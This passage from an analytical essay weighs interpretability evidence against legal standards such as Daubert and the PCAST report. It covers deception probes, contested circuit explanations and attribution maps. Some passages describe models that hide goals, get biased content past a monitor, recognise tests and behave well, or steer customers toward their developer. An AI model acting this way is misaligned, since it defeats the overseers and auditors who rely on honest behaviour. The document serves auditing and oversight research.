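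The second ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Semrau took the test without the prosecution's knowledge, so he could have kept a bad result to himself and risked nothing by taking it. His lawyers also wanted to use it to bolster his credibility, which was for the jury to judge. Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, not that he had told the truth on any particular question.

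The appeals court decided only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, and it left open the possibility that lie detection by brain scan might become admissible one day. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right given what people knew at the time. A month before the ruling, the judge in a Maryland murder trial had refused similar evidence that might have helped the defendant, because scientists did not generally accept it, as the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* recounts.

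### How a model differs from a brain

A deception probe resembles Laken's scan because researchers train it on staged lies and hope it will recognise lies told when something is at stake. Excellent laboratory results alone would not have satisfied the Sixth Circuit. A developer that probes its model in private and publishes the result only if it is clean takes as little risk as Semrau did.

But a model is much easier to test than a defendant. The developer can give an opposing expert a copy with exactly the same weights, and she can run it a million times or change an activation to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also train a hundred models to pursue a hidden goal and test the method on them, whereas Laken could not ethically have recruited a hundred people to defraud Medicare. The court's doubt about whether the method could be tested is therefore weaker for models, at least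 if planted goals resemble natural ones. It may still be as hard to tell whether the released model has a hidden goal as it was to tell what Semrau was thinking.

In other ways, a model is harder to study than a human brain. Human brains have roughly the same layout and change slowly. Two models can represent the same concept differently, so a probe trained on one may not work on another, and developers replace their models every few months. Researchers would have to validate the method for building probes and then check each new probe on its own model. A developer could also, deliberately or not, train away the signal a probe relies on without removing the behaviour.

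### Two accounts of one small network

Interpretability also has a cautionary case, a pair of contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues use to argue for auditing standards. Both papers studied small networks that combine two reorderings of a list. For example, if one reordering swaps the first two cards in a hand and another reverses the whole hand, the network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five cards can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs, each with a known answer.

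*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the network sorts reorderings into sets, such as all those that send the first card to fifth place, and rules out the sets that cannot contain the answer. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted both papers.

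Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on differences in experimental method. That seems doubtful, because Stander and colleagues say they recreated the earlier setup precisely. The disagreement was mostly about what the same kind of network was doing. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that each team had correctly described properties of individual neurons but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

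Wu and colleagues tested the explanations unusually strictly. They turned each one into a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every question. A good explanation should give a high guarantee quickly. For 100 networks trained on five-item reorderings, the explanation based on sets never gave a guarantee above 0%. Their own explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every question. For roughly half of the networks it gave no guarantee above 0%, and many of those turned out to work differently from the explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the translation into a program may be at fault.

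Their most worrying result for a court concerns experiments that alter a network's internals and measure the effect. Stander and colleagues had used such experiments to support their account. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not work as that account describes, and the effects were in the same direction. An expert could have testified truthfully that experiments on the model were consistent with her explanation, and the explanation could still have been false. Anyone can check one of these networks completely in about two seconds by testing it on every possible input, which is impossible with a chatbot.

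### What peer review certifies

Conference reviewers decide whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to publish. They rarely rerun the experiments, and they don't measure how often the method gives a wrong answer. Publication is still useful because it lets other researchers find mistakes, as Wu and colleagues did. But their correction came more than a year after the first paper, and a trial could have ended in the meantime.

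General acceptance has a similar weakness. PCAST gives little weight to examiners' defense of bite-mark analysis, and points out that pseudosciences also have professional societies and journals.

Lan and colleagues want to supplement peer review with continuous review, a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. The platform would also record which results each claim depends on and warn everyone who relied on a result if it fails. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines. Early examples of these include running a method on a scrambled network, reporting negative cases and repeating the analysis with different random seeds.

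They illustrate the idea with an imaginary audit of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the data, rerun the experiments on fresh prompts and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". Patching a component might raise that probability from 20% to 30%, but also raise the probability of "not urgent" from 30% to 45%, because both take probability from irrelevant words. The component would not have moved the model towards either decision. In the imaginary audit, several components that looked important lose their effect when the auditors compare the two labels directly, and the study's main claim fails even though all its numbers were reproducible.

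Lan and colleagues propose drafting standards now and revising them often, in answer to the complaint that standards are premature. They don't ask anyone to stop using interpretability in the meantime, but they warn against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. Their platform has no user community yet. Even good guidelines would not be enough for supporters of waiting, because analysts can follow a protocol perfectly and still be wrong at an unknown rate.

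### Deciding without the evidence

Regulators can't always wait for validated methods, and a regulator who ignores internal findings may have to rely on behavioural tests that a model can detect and pass. PCAST faced a similar complaint from practitioners who feared that prosecutors would lose cases without bite-mark evidence. It replied that the solution is to develop valid methods rather than admit invalid ones.

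That reply works well in a criminal trial, because the law requires acquittal when the evidence is insufficient. AI regulation has no equivalent general rule. Excluding internal findings mainly helps the developer if the regulator must prove a model dangerous to block its release, but it works against the developer if the developer must prove the model safe. Supporters of waiting therefore can't claim that their rule is the cautious one unless they say who carries the burden of proof.

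Those who favour waiting also have to apply their standard evenly. Behavioural tests have no known miss rate for hidden objectives either, so a critic who excludes a clean probe reading should not accept a clean behavioural test as proof that a model has no hidden objective. Applying the standard evenly partly answers the worry that waiting favours the weaker evidence, but it leaves the regulator with little evidence from any source that hidden objectives are absent. Admitting the untested probe would not necessarily improve her decision, since officials and jurors may give it more weight than it deserves, especially if it comes with a persuasive picture.

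PCAST's distinction between investigation and prosecution suggests a compromise. Detectives may follow up leads from exploratory methods, but prosecutors need reliable methods to prove guilt. A regulator could likewise order more tests when an unvalidated probe detects a problem, but not approve a model on the grounds that the probe detected nothing.

Someone also has to run the validation trials. PCAST proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no stake in the outcome, evaluate forensic methods and report every year, with $4 million in extra funding. Interpretability would need a similar body with access to realistic models, which developers mostly control. Developers would have more reason to cooperate if a validated method brought them benefits such as faster approval or a stronger defence in court.

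## The case for judging tested performance and using internal findings as leads

PCAST's trials would test the inspection method, whereas Konrad and colleagues would test the deployed system on its intended job. Under their approach, a regulator could approve a system even if nobody could explain how it works. They accept what they call the open-box principle, that knowing a model's mechanism is useful evidence about whether to deploy it. They reject the "open-box fallacy" of making that knowledge the deciding condition for approval.

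### Licensing surgeons and models

A medical board may examine a surgeon on how a disease works, but it licenses her without asking what happens in her brain when she decides to operate. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability for malpractice and the power to revoke her licence. Konrad and colleagues conclude that a regulator who demands a mechanistic explanation of every AI system departs from normal practice.

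They also argue that a model should be approved for a particular use, because its ability varies so much between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. A hospital might therefore be able to use a model to draft letters but not to diagnose patients.

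Their alternative, Verification Coverage, has six components:

| Component | What it records | Example for an X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose | Share of scans that are adult chest X-rays |
| Verifier strength | Whether someone can check the outputs | A trial against radiologists' diagnoses |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether anyone would notice failures after release | A statistical plan for tracking missed diagnoses |
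| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible | A named hospital trust |
| Contestability | Whether affected people can get reasons and appeal | A second reading on request |
| Revocation readiness | What would end the approval, and who decides | A miss rate that triggers withdrawal |

Each of the six components scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest score, so a zero on any required component blocks approval. Interpretability is one of four kinds of evidence that can inform these scores, rather than a component itself. The other three are behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people.

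The monitoring rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found a prospective study of performance after release in the documents for only 62. If those documents are complete, the rule would have blocked about nine in ten of the devices. But because the scores are yes-or-no, a hospital that checks its classifier every day gets the same 1 as one that barely meets the minimum, and someone still has to judge what the minimum should be.

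The comparison with surgeons works well for competence but less well for motive. A medical board can assume that almost every candidate wants her patients to live, whereas a regulator may be trying to find out whether something similar is true of an advanced model. A model can also do harm on a larger scale than a bad surgeon, who harms only her own patients until the board stops her, because a thousand hospitals can install the same model on the same day. Monitoring and revocation protect people only if failures show up early and the damage is small enough to bear.

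### Where the 53 points come from

Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model doesn't amount to controlling it, and they rely on a 53-point gap between what a clinical model represented internally and what it did. The figure comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Interpretability without actionability*, used 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to assess each case, then searched its answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A probe trained on the physicians' labels ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The 53-point gap is the difference between these two percentages.

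The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little. The best probe was right in about 385 of the 400 cases and the model's answers were right in 281, an accuracy gap of 26 points. Some of that gap comes from the phrase search. The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so the model often advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which the search counted as a miss. When Basu and colleagues improved the search, the model's detection rate rose to 73% and the gap, by their own measure, shrank to 25 points. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and a good answer to those might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

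The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. A probe that could only distinguish the physician's writing from the patients' would have been right 80% of the time. The real probe did much better, so it was detecting more than the source of the text. But its errors, about 15 in total, could include all 12 of the hazards in the real messages.

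The 53-point gap measures detection rather than control, although Konrad and colleagues' abstract describes it as a gap between internal representations and "output correction". Basu and colleagues tested correction separately, by altering the models' internals in four ways. The best result came from adding a pattern to Qwen's activations, which fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. This is fair evidence that analysts can't yet repair such errors reliably by editing activations, at least in two small models on one task, but it is poor evidence against using a probe to find the errors. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

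### Findings that tell an auditor where to look

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the patching guides described earlier, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he had changed his mind by May 2025. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he predicts that neither internal nor behavioural methods will become highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still use interpretability alongside other imperfect safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. When a reader pointed to the success of deception probes, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

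Nanda wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, which he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in an essay. He later read the essay more closely and found that Amodei had claimed less than that. He added a correction but stood by the rest of the post.

In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind went further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its methods by whether they solve practical tasks. A companion post describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserted a security hole into a company's monitoring code, for example, investigators would use internal evidence, along with anything else that helps, to find out whether the model was scheming or confused. They would start from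 one known act and wouldn't have to prove anything about the model in general.

An auditor can also start with an internal finding and use it to decide what to test. If the model repeatedly misbehaves in the test, that behaviour becomes the proof. A judge or regulator can see the behaviour without having to trust a probe. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that non-behavioural methods alone could persuade people that a model is deceptive.

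Some interpretability tools are better at supplying leads than proof. According to Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of simpler patterns called features, are good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for that question. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that puts activations into words. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the tool produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not voiced any suspicion. That sentence could be wrong, but it gives researchers a reason to make the scenario more realistic and see whether Claude still declines.

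Leads can also waste an auditor's time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study from Anthropic, scored interpretability tools by how much they helped an AI agent judge whether some feature of a prompt was driving a model's behaviour. The results were negative overall. The tools helped in some cases, but Anthropic's *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, which describes the same work, reports that in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs almost never contained causal claims. The study is a harsh test of leads because the agent already had a claim to judge, and anyone able to run the model could have checked that claim by changing the prompt. A tool that suggests a claim nobody had considered could still be useful.

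### One lead, followed through

Suppose a developer sells cloud storage and also sells an AI assistant that helps companies choose cloud storage. An auditor finds a feature that is active whenever the developer's name appears. It is also active when the assistant compares other companies' offers and nobody has mentioned the developer. She suspects the assistant has a hidden objective of steering customers towards the developer's product.

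She writes 1,000 comparisons between two identical services, one of which costs 10% more. In one version the dearer offer carries the developer's name, and in the other it carries the name of an equally well-known competitor. The cheaper offer always comes from a third company. Before running anything, she records what will count as confirmation: the assistant must recommend the dearer offer at least 5 percentage points more often under the developer's name, and a colleague must get the same result with fresh prompts. Lan and colleagues likewise recommend registering tests in advance and reporting the uncertainty. Here are two possible results:

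| Result | Dearer offer chosen, developer's name | Dearer offer chosen, competitor's name | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead confirmed | 31% | 12% | 19 points (15.5 to 22.5) |
| Lead not confirmed | 12.4% | 12% | 0.4 points (−2.5 to 3.3) |

If the lead is confirmed, she should report the size of the bias, the prompts, the model version and her colleague's result. The finding would stand even if she had completely misunderstood the feature. She should also disclose how many other leads she tested. If each test had a 5% chance of confirming a worthless lead, testing 100 such leads would produce about five false confirmations, which is why it matters that her colleague repeats the test. Leads are easy to find. In Basu and colleagues' sparse autoencoder, 3,695 of the 16,384 features were associated with hazardous cases, yet forcing the top 20 to the levels seen in correct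 answers changed none of the model's decisions. Forcing random features changed none either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

She should not yet report a hidden *objective*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarises loan applications and has learned to get criticism of applicants of certain nationalities past a monitor by never mentioning nationality. The model might be planning to deceive the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of phrasing. The paper compares this with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. One can test whether the dog is trying to fool its owner by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical.

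The auditor can do the same by telling the assistant, in half the prompts, that an independent consultant will check its recommendation. If the bias disappears only in those prompts, it is more likely to be strategic, though training could also have produced a reflex triggered by the word "consultant". *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, asks researchers to list two to five rival explanations and to avoid the language of intent unless they have causal evidence from inside the model. Internal findings may therefore matter again after the behaviour is proved, if the dispute is about why it happens.

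If the test doesn't confirm the lead, her report should still describe the feature and the test. She can say that any bias is probably below about 3 points under the conditions she tested. She can't say either that the assistant has no hidden objective or that it has one and is suppressing it.

### When no test confirms the lead

An unconfirmed lead may be a false alarm. The feature might only mark the company that made the assistant, a fact the model can represent without acting on it. But the lead might also be real, and the assistant might have recognised the test and behaved well. The auditor looked inside the model because behavioural tests have this weakness. Under Bayes' rule, how much a negative test result should reassure her depends on *d*, the chance that the test would have exposed a real objective. Suppose she thinks the lead is as likely to be real as not, and that the test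 never confirms a false lead. If *d* is 80%, a negative result lowers her estimate that the lead is real from 50% to 17%. If *d* is only 10%, because the assistant usually recognises such tests, her estimate is still 47%.

Her report should therefore estimate *d*. She could do this by running the same test on copies of the assistant with a planted bias, though a natural bias may be harder to expose. She could also try to raise *d* by suppressing the assistant's recognition of tests, but Google DeepMind's team warns that it is hard to tell whether the behaviour then changes because the model no longer recognises the test or because of side effects. The estimate is even harder to make for deception in general. Anyone can see which storage offer the assistant recommended, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, even among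 models trained to deceive.

Konrad and colleagues' answer to this problem is the weakest part of their case. They accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and they call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They then cite the 53-point gap to argue that understanding a model doesn't give anyone control over it. But a regulator who finds a hidden objective can refuse approval without knowing how to remove it. For these cases, their concession brings them close to Seth and Sankarapu's position, and both positions need a measured miss rate.

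A regulator's response to an unconfirmed lead should depend on the harm that would follow if the lead were correct. She could let the storage assistant go on sale, compare its recommendations with market prices every month and withdraw it if a bias appears. A bias would cost customers some money before she found it. If a model controls a power grid, a blackout might be the first confirmation, so she would have good reason to require human approval of the model's actions until the lead is resolved.

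That precaution puts more careful developers at a disadvantage unless the regulator requires everyone to search their models. A developer that searches will find leads it can't resolve and face restrictions, which it could have avoided by never looking and having nothing to report.

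## Whether attribution maps show what a model relied on

An auditor looking for leads may well start with an attribution map, because it often takes only seconds to make. Some lenders and device makers also offer attributions as the reasons for a decision, which makes the map evidence. Under the first Daubert factor, a judge would ask whether anyone can test the claim behind the map and whether the claim has held up when tested. "The model relied on this part of the input" is too vague to test. An expert can make it testable by stating what the model would have output if that part had been different, because anyone with access to the model can then change that part and rerun it.

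### How analysts compute the scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a feature *j*,

gradient score of *j* = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ⱼ

If a loan score rises by 0.002 for each extra $1,000 of income, the gradient for income is 0.002 per $1,000. The gradient is exact only for small changes. It may be zero for an applicant who earns far more than the lender requires, because another $1,000 would not change her score, even though the lender would have refused her without her income.

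Integrated Gradients gets around this by comparing the input with a baseline *x*′, such as a black image or an average applicant. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance:

score of *j* = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ⱼ dα

Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP computes or estimates, need no gradients. The analyst defines *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the features in the set *S* have their real values. With *d* features in total, the credit for feature *j* is

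φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *j*. The second bracket is what *j* adds to the set, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. Seven features have 128 sets, but thirty have more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so for larger models analysts usually rely on samples or shortcuts.

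### A loan that needs both income and tenure

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income and job tenure both suffice. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the income suffices and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x*₂ do the same for tenure. The decision is then

*f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂

An applicant at (1,1) gets the loan. To find her Shapley values against a baseline of (0,0), the analyst adds her two features in each order and averages the credit each feature receives. If income is added first, it changes nothing, and tenure then takes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. In the other order, income gets all the credit, so each feature's Shapley value is one half. If the baseline is instead (1,0), which represents a person with enough income but too little tenure, the applicant's income matches the baseline and tenure gets all the credit.

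| Method and baseline | Credit to income | Credit to tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline (0,0) | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley, baseline (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same credits as Shapley for all three baselines, and every row is correct. A stated reason is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline. For example, if the lender tells the applicant that tenure was the reason, that correctly explains what set the applicant apart from people with a good income and short tenure, but it wrongly implies that income didn't matter.

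Even when the baseline is named, the scores can fail to show how the rule works. A second lender might set the chance of approval at (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. Against (0,0), its attributions are also one half each. But without the tenure, the applicant would be refused under the first rule, while her chance of approval would only halve under the second.

Refusals cause more trouble. Suppose a man falls short on both income and tenure, at (0,0). Compared with an approved applicant, he loses half a point on each feature, and he could easily conclude that fixing one would get him halfway to approval, when it would not change the decision at all. Compared with a refused applicant at (1,0), he scores zero on both features, as if nothing had counted against him. The lender could avoid both mistakes by telling him in words that he needs both more income and longer tenure.

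Someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this among five choices that distinguish the methods, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. One option replaces the absent feature's value with values from all other applicants. Another uses only applicants who match the applicant in question on the features that are present. For example, a model might use income alone in a town where the richer half all live in the north and the poorer half in the south. For a rich northerner, the first option gives income ½ and postcode 0, while the second gives each of them ¼, because postcode is enough to predict income. A plaintiff who alleges discrimination by neighbourhood could show a jury the second result, even though the model doesn't use postcode. The first option has a different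 weakness, which is that it tests the model on rich southerners when the town has none.

### Scrambling the network

If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which could only be memorised. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images.

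Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any model, and hardly changed even when every weight was random. An expert who relied on such a map would therefore have given the same opinion about an untrained network.

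Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible long after the top layers of the network were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the outline appears whatever the gradient is.

These results rule out using a failed method to show what networks like those tested have learned. They don't validate the methods that passed, because a program that turned the weights into random static would also pass, since new weights would give new static. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, so a method that fails on one task may pass on another. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

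Newer methods have had mixed results. All the methods in *GeoXplain* (2026) passed on Aurora, a weather forecasting model, though the paper warns that passing does not establish scientific validity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP, whose maps stayed almost identical (rank correlation of about 1.00) after the last three layers of an image network were randomized.

The result of a sanity check can also depend on how the analyst measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image classifier, one type of map still scored 0.963 out of 1 on a common similarity measure after randomisation. But the tenth of the image it ranked as most important overlapped with the original map's top tenth by only 10.9%, when chance would give 10%. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead compares the calculations behind the maps, which can distinguish a trained network from a random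 one even when their maps look alike. An expert who testifies that a method "passed the sanity check" should therefore have to name the network and the similarity measure, and say whether she chose the measure before seeing the result.

### When the methods disagree

Several methods may pass and still produce different maps. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six methods to the same predictions. Four were based on gradients. The other two were KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

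One neural network predicted each defendant's COMPAS risk group from seven facts, such as age and number of prior crimes. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. Sampling error in the Shapley values can't explain this, because Krishna and colleagues calculated them exactly from all 128 combinations of the seven facts. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Methods sometimes agreed well on photographs, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

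In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had met such disagreements at work. Of the 14 practitioners in a separate survey who had faced the problem, half resolved it with a personal rule of thumb and about a third described no method. Some participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. An expert witness who did the same would struggle to show that she had applied a reliable method.

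The study shows that the methods can't be treated as interchangeable. It doesn't show that any of them is wrong, since the loan example also has conflicting answers that are all correct. Agreement wouldn't show that the methods are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training, so two methods might agree only because the model was trained to make them agree.

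### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering every method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect when the model adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

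The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one input, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. She may use any rule she likes to get from the attribution to an answer. Her sensitivity is the chance that she detects the behaviour when it is there, and her specificity is the chance that she correctly reports its absence. In the worst case,

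specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 50% for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its score is 0 at zero income, climbs to 0.9 at $80,000, then falls steadily and is still falling when it reaches 0.8 at $100,000. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so an applicant earning $100,000 has an attribution of +0.8 against a baseline of zero income. Yet a small raise would lower her score. She would have the same attribution under a second model whose score climbs steadily to 0.8 at $100,000 and keeps climbing, but there a raise would increase her score. One can get any attribution with any behaviour near her income by changing the model's scores at incomes far from hers. A positive attribution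 therefore doesn't prove that increasing a feature raises the output, nor does an attribution of zero prove that the model ignores the feature.

The theorem applies only if the model could contain bends like these, as most neural networks could, and if the baseline includes inputs outside the range in question. It doesn't apply to linear models, which these methods describe correctly, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. It concerns the worst case, so real networks might behave better.

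Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests examined one pixel at a time, so maps of larger regions may be more reliable than these results suggest.

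They propose rerunning the model many times instead. For a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 reruns would have a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect above 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation lets its recipient rule out about the model's other predictions. For decision trees of unlimited depth, she can rule out nothing from SHAP values, however many she collects. SHAP values become informative if she knows the tree is shallow, and gradients do if she knows they can't change suddenly. A lender would therefore have to disclose a limit on the model's complexity along with the attribution scores.

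"Rule out" here means to rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. Civil courts need only probability, so attributions may still be relevant evidence despite this result. But the expert needs some other reason to believe that the model is well behaved between the points she has checked.

The same paper is relevant to lenders who explain a refusal by naming a change that would have reversed it. If that change is the smallest that would have worked, the applicant also learns that every smaller change would have failed. Most software finds a small change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest, so the applicant learns only that this particular change would have reversed the refusal.

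*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to a single model, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a lender that retrains its model every month might give the same applicant "income" as the reason for a decision in May and "tax paid" in June. Both reasons could be true of the model in use at the time, and a court reviewing one decision needs to consider only the model that made it.

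### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can score attributions directly if they write the rule that determines the labels. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables with 20 columns, only five or six of which affected the label, and trained a neural network on each. The figures below show what share of the credit went to the irrelevant columns.

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
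|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Katakam's own method | 7% | 24% | 40% |

The last column is closest to the loan rule, where one feature matters only in combination with another. But the figures may overstate the methods' errors. Katakam checks attributions against the rule behind the data, but an attribution is supposed to describe the network. The networks had fitted their noisy training labels perfectly and may have used some of the irrelevant input columns to do so. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building models from known formulas, so the correct attribution follows from the formula and a stated baseline.

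### Attribution for language models

Attribution has not clearly worked better for language models. The usual tests delete the highest-scoring words and check whether the answer becomes less likely, or keep only those words and check whether the model still gives the same answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses both tests on recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Claims about which words mattered can be refuted this way, but the results are hard to interpret.

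Deleting a sentence from the input can fail to show that a model used it, because the model may have learned the answer in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences each attribution method selected had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from memory. If a chatbot still gives the right birthplace after an analyst deletes the sentence that contained it, the chatbot didn't need that sentence but may still have used it.

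Scores for attribution methods can also mislead. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method may score better simply because the altered text keeps more of the original, so a fair comparison must hold that amount constant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a requirement that courts could adopt. An attribution must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the model must have been trained on such alterations. Without that training, the test may only show how the model reacts to text with parts missing.

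Another kind of map shows attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. A high weight doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the answer, though the weights look authoritative because they come from the model's own calculation. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, cites a 2022 study in which the raw weights suggested the wrong direction in 28–48% of cases.

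Results are also modest for features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of altering those features. The scores correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not reliably predict its direction.

Researchers can also ask the model what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to answer this better and measures how often they leave out information that influenced the answer and how often they list information that didn't. Courts ask for error rates like these. In a particular lawsuit, though, an expert who can rerun the model with and without the information doesn't need the model's account.

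### Where an attribution is enough

The critics' results still allow a solid defence of attribution in small models that use tabular data. With seven features, an expert can calculate the Shapley values exactly, and an opposing expert with the same model, applicant and baseline will get the same numbers. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, the most common version of SHAP recovers each effect exactly, measured from its average, as Günther and colleagues note. In the scorecard example, the claim that recent inquiries lowered the applicant's score by 45 points compared with people who just passed is precise, and anyone could test it by changing the number of inquiries and recalculating the score.

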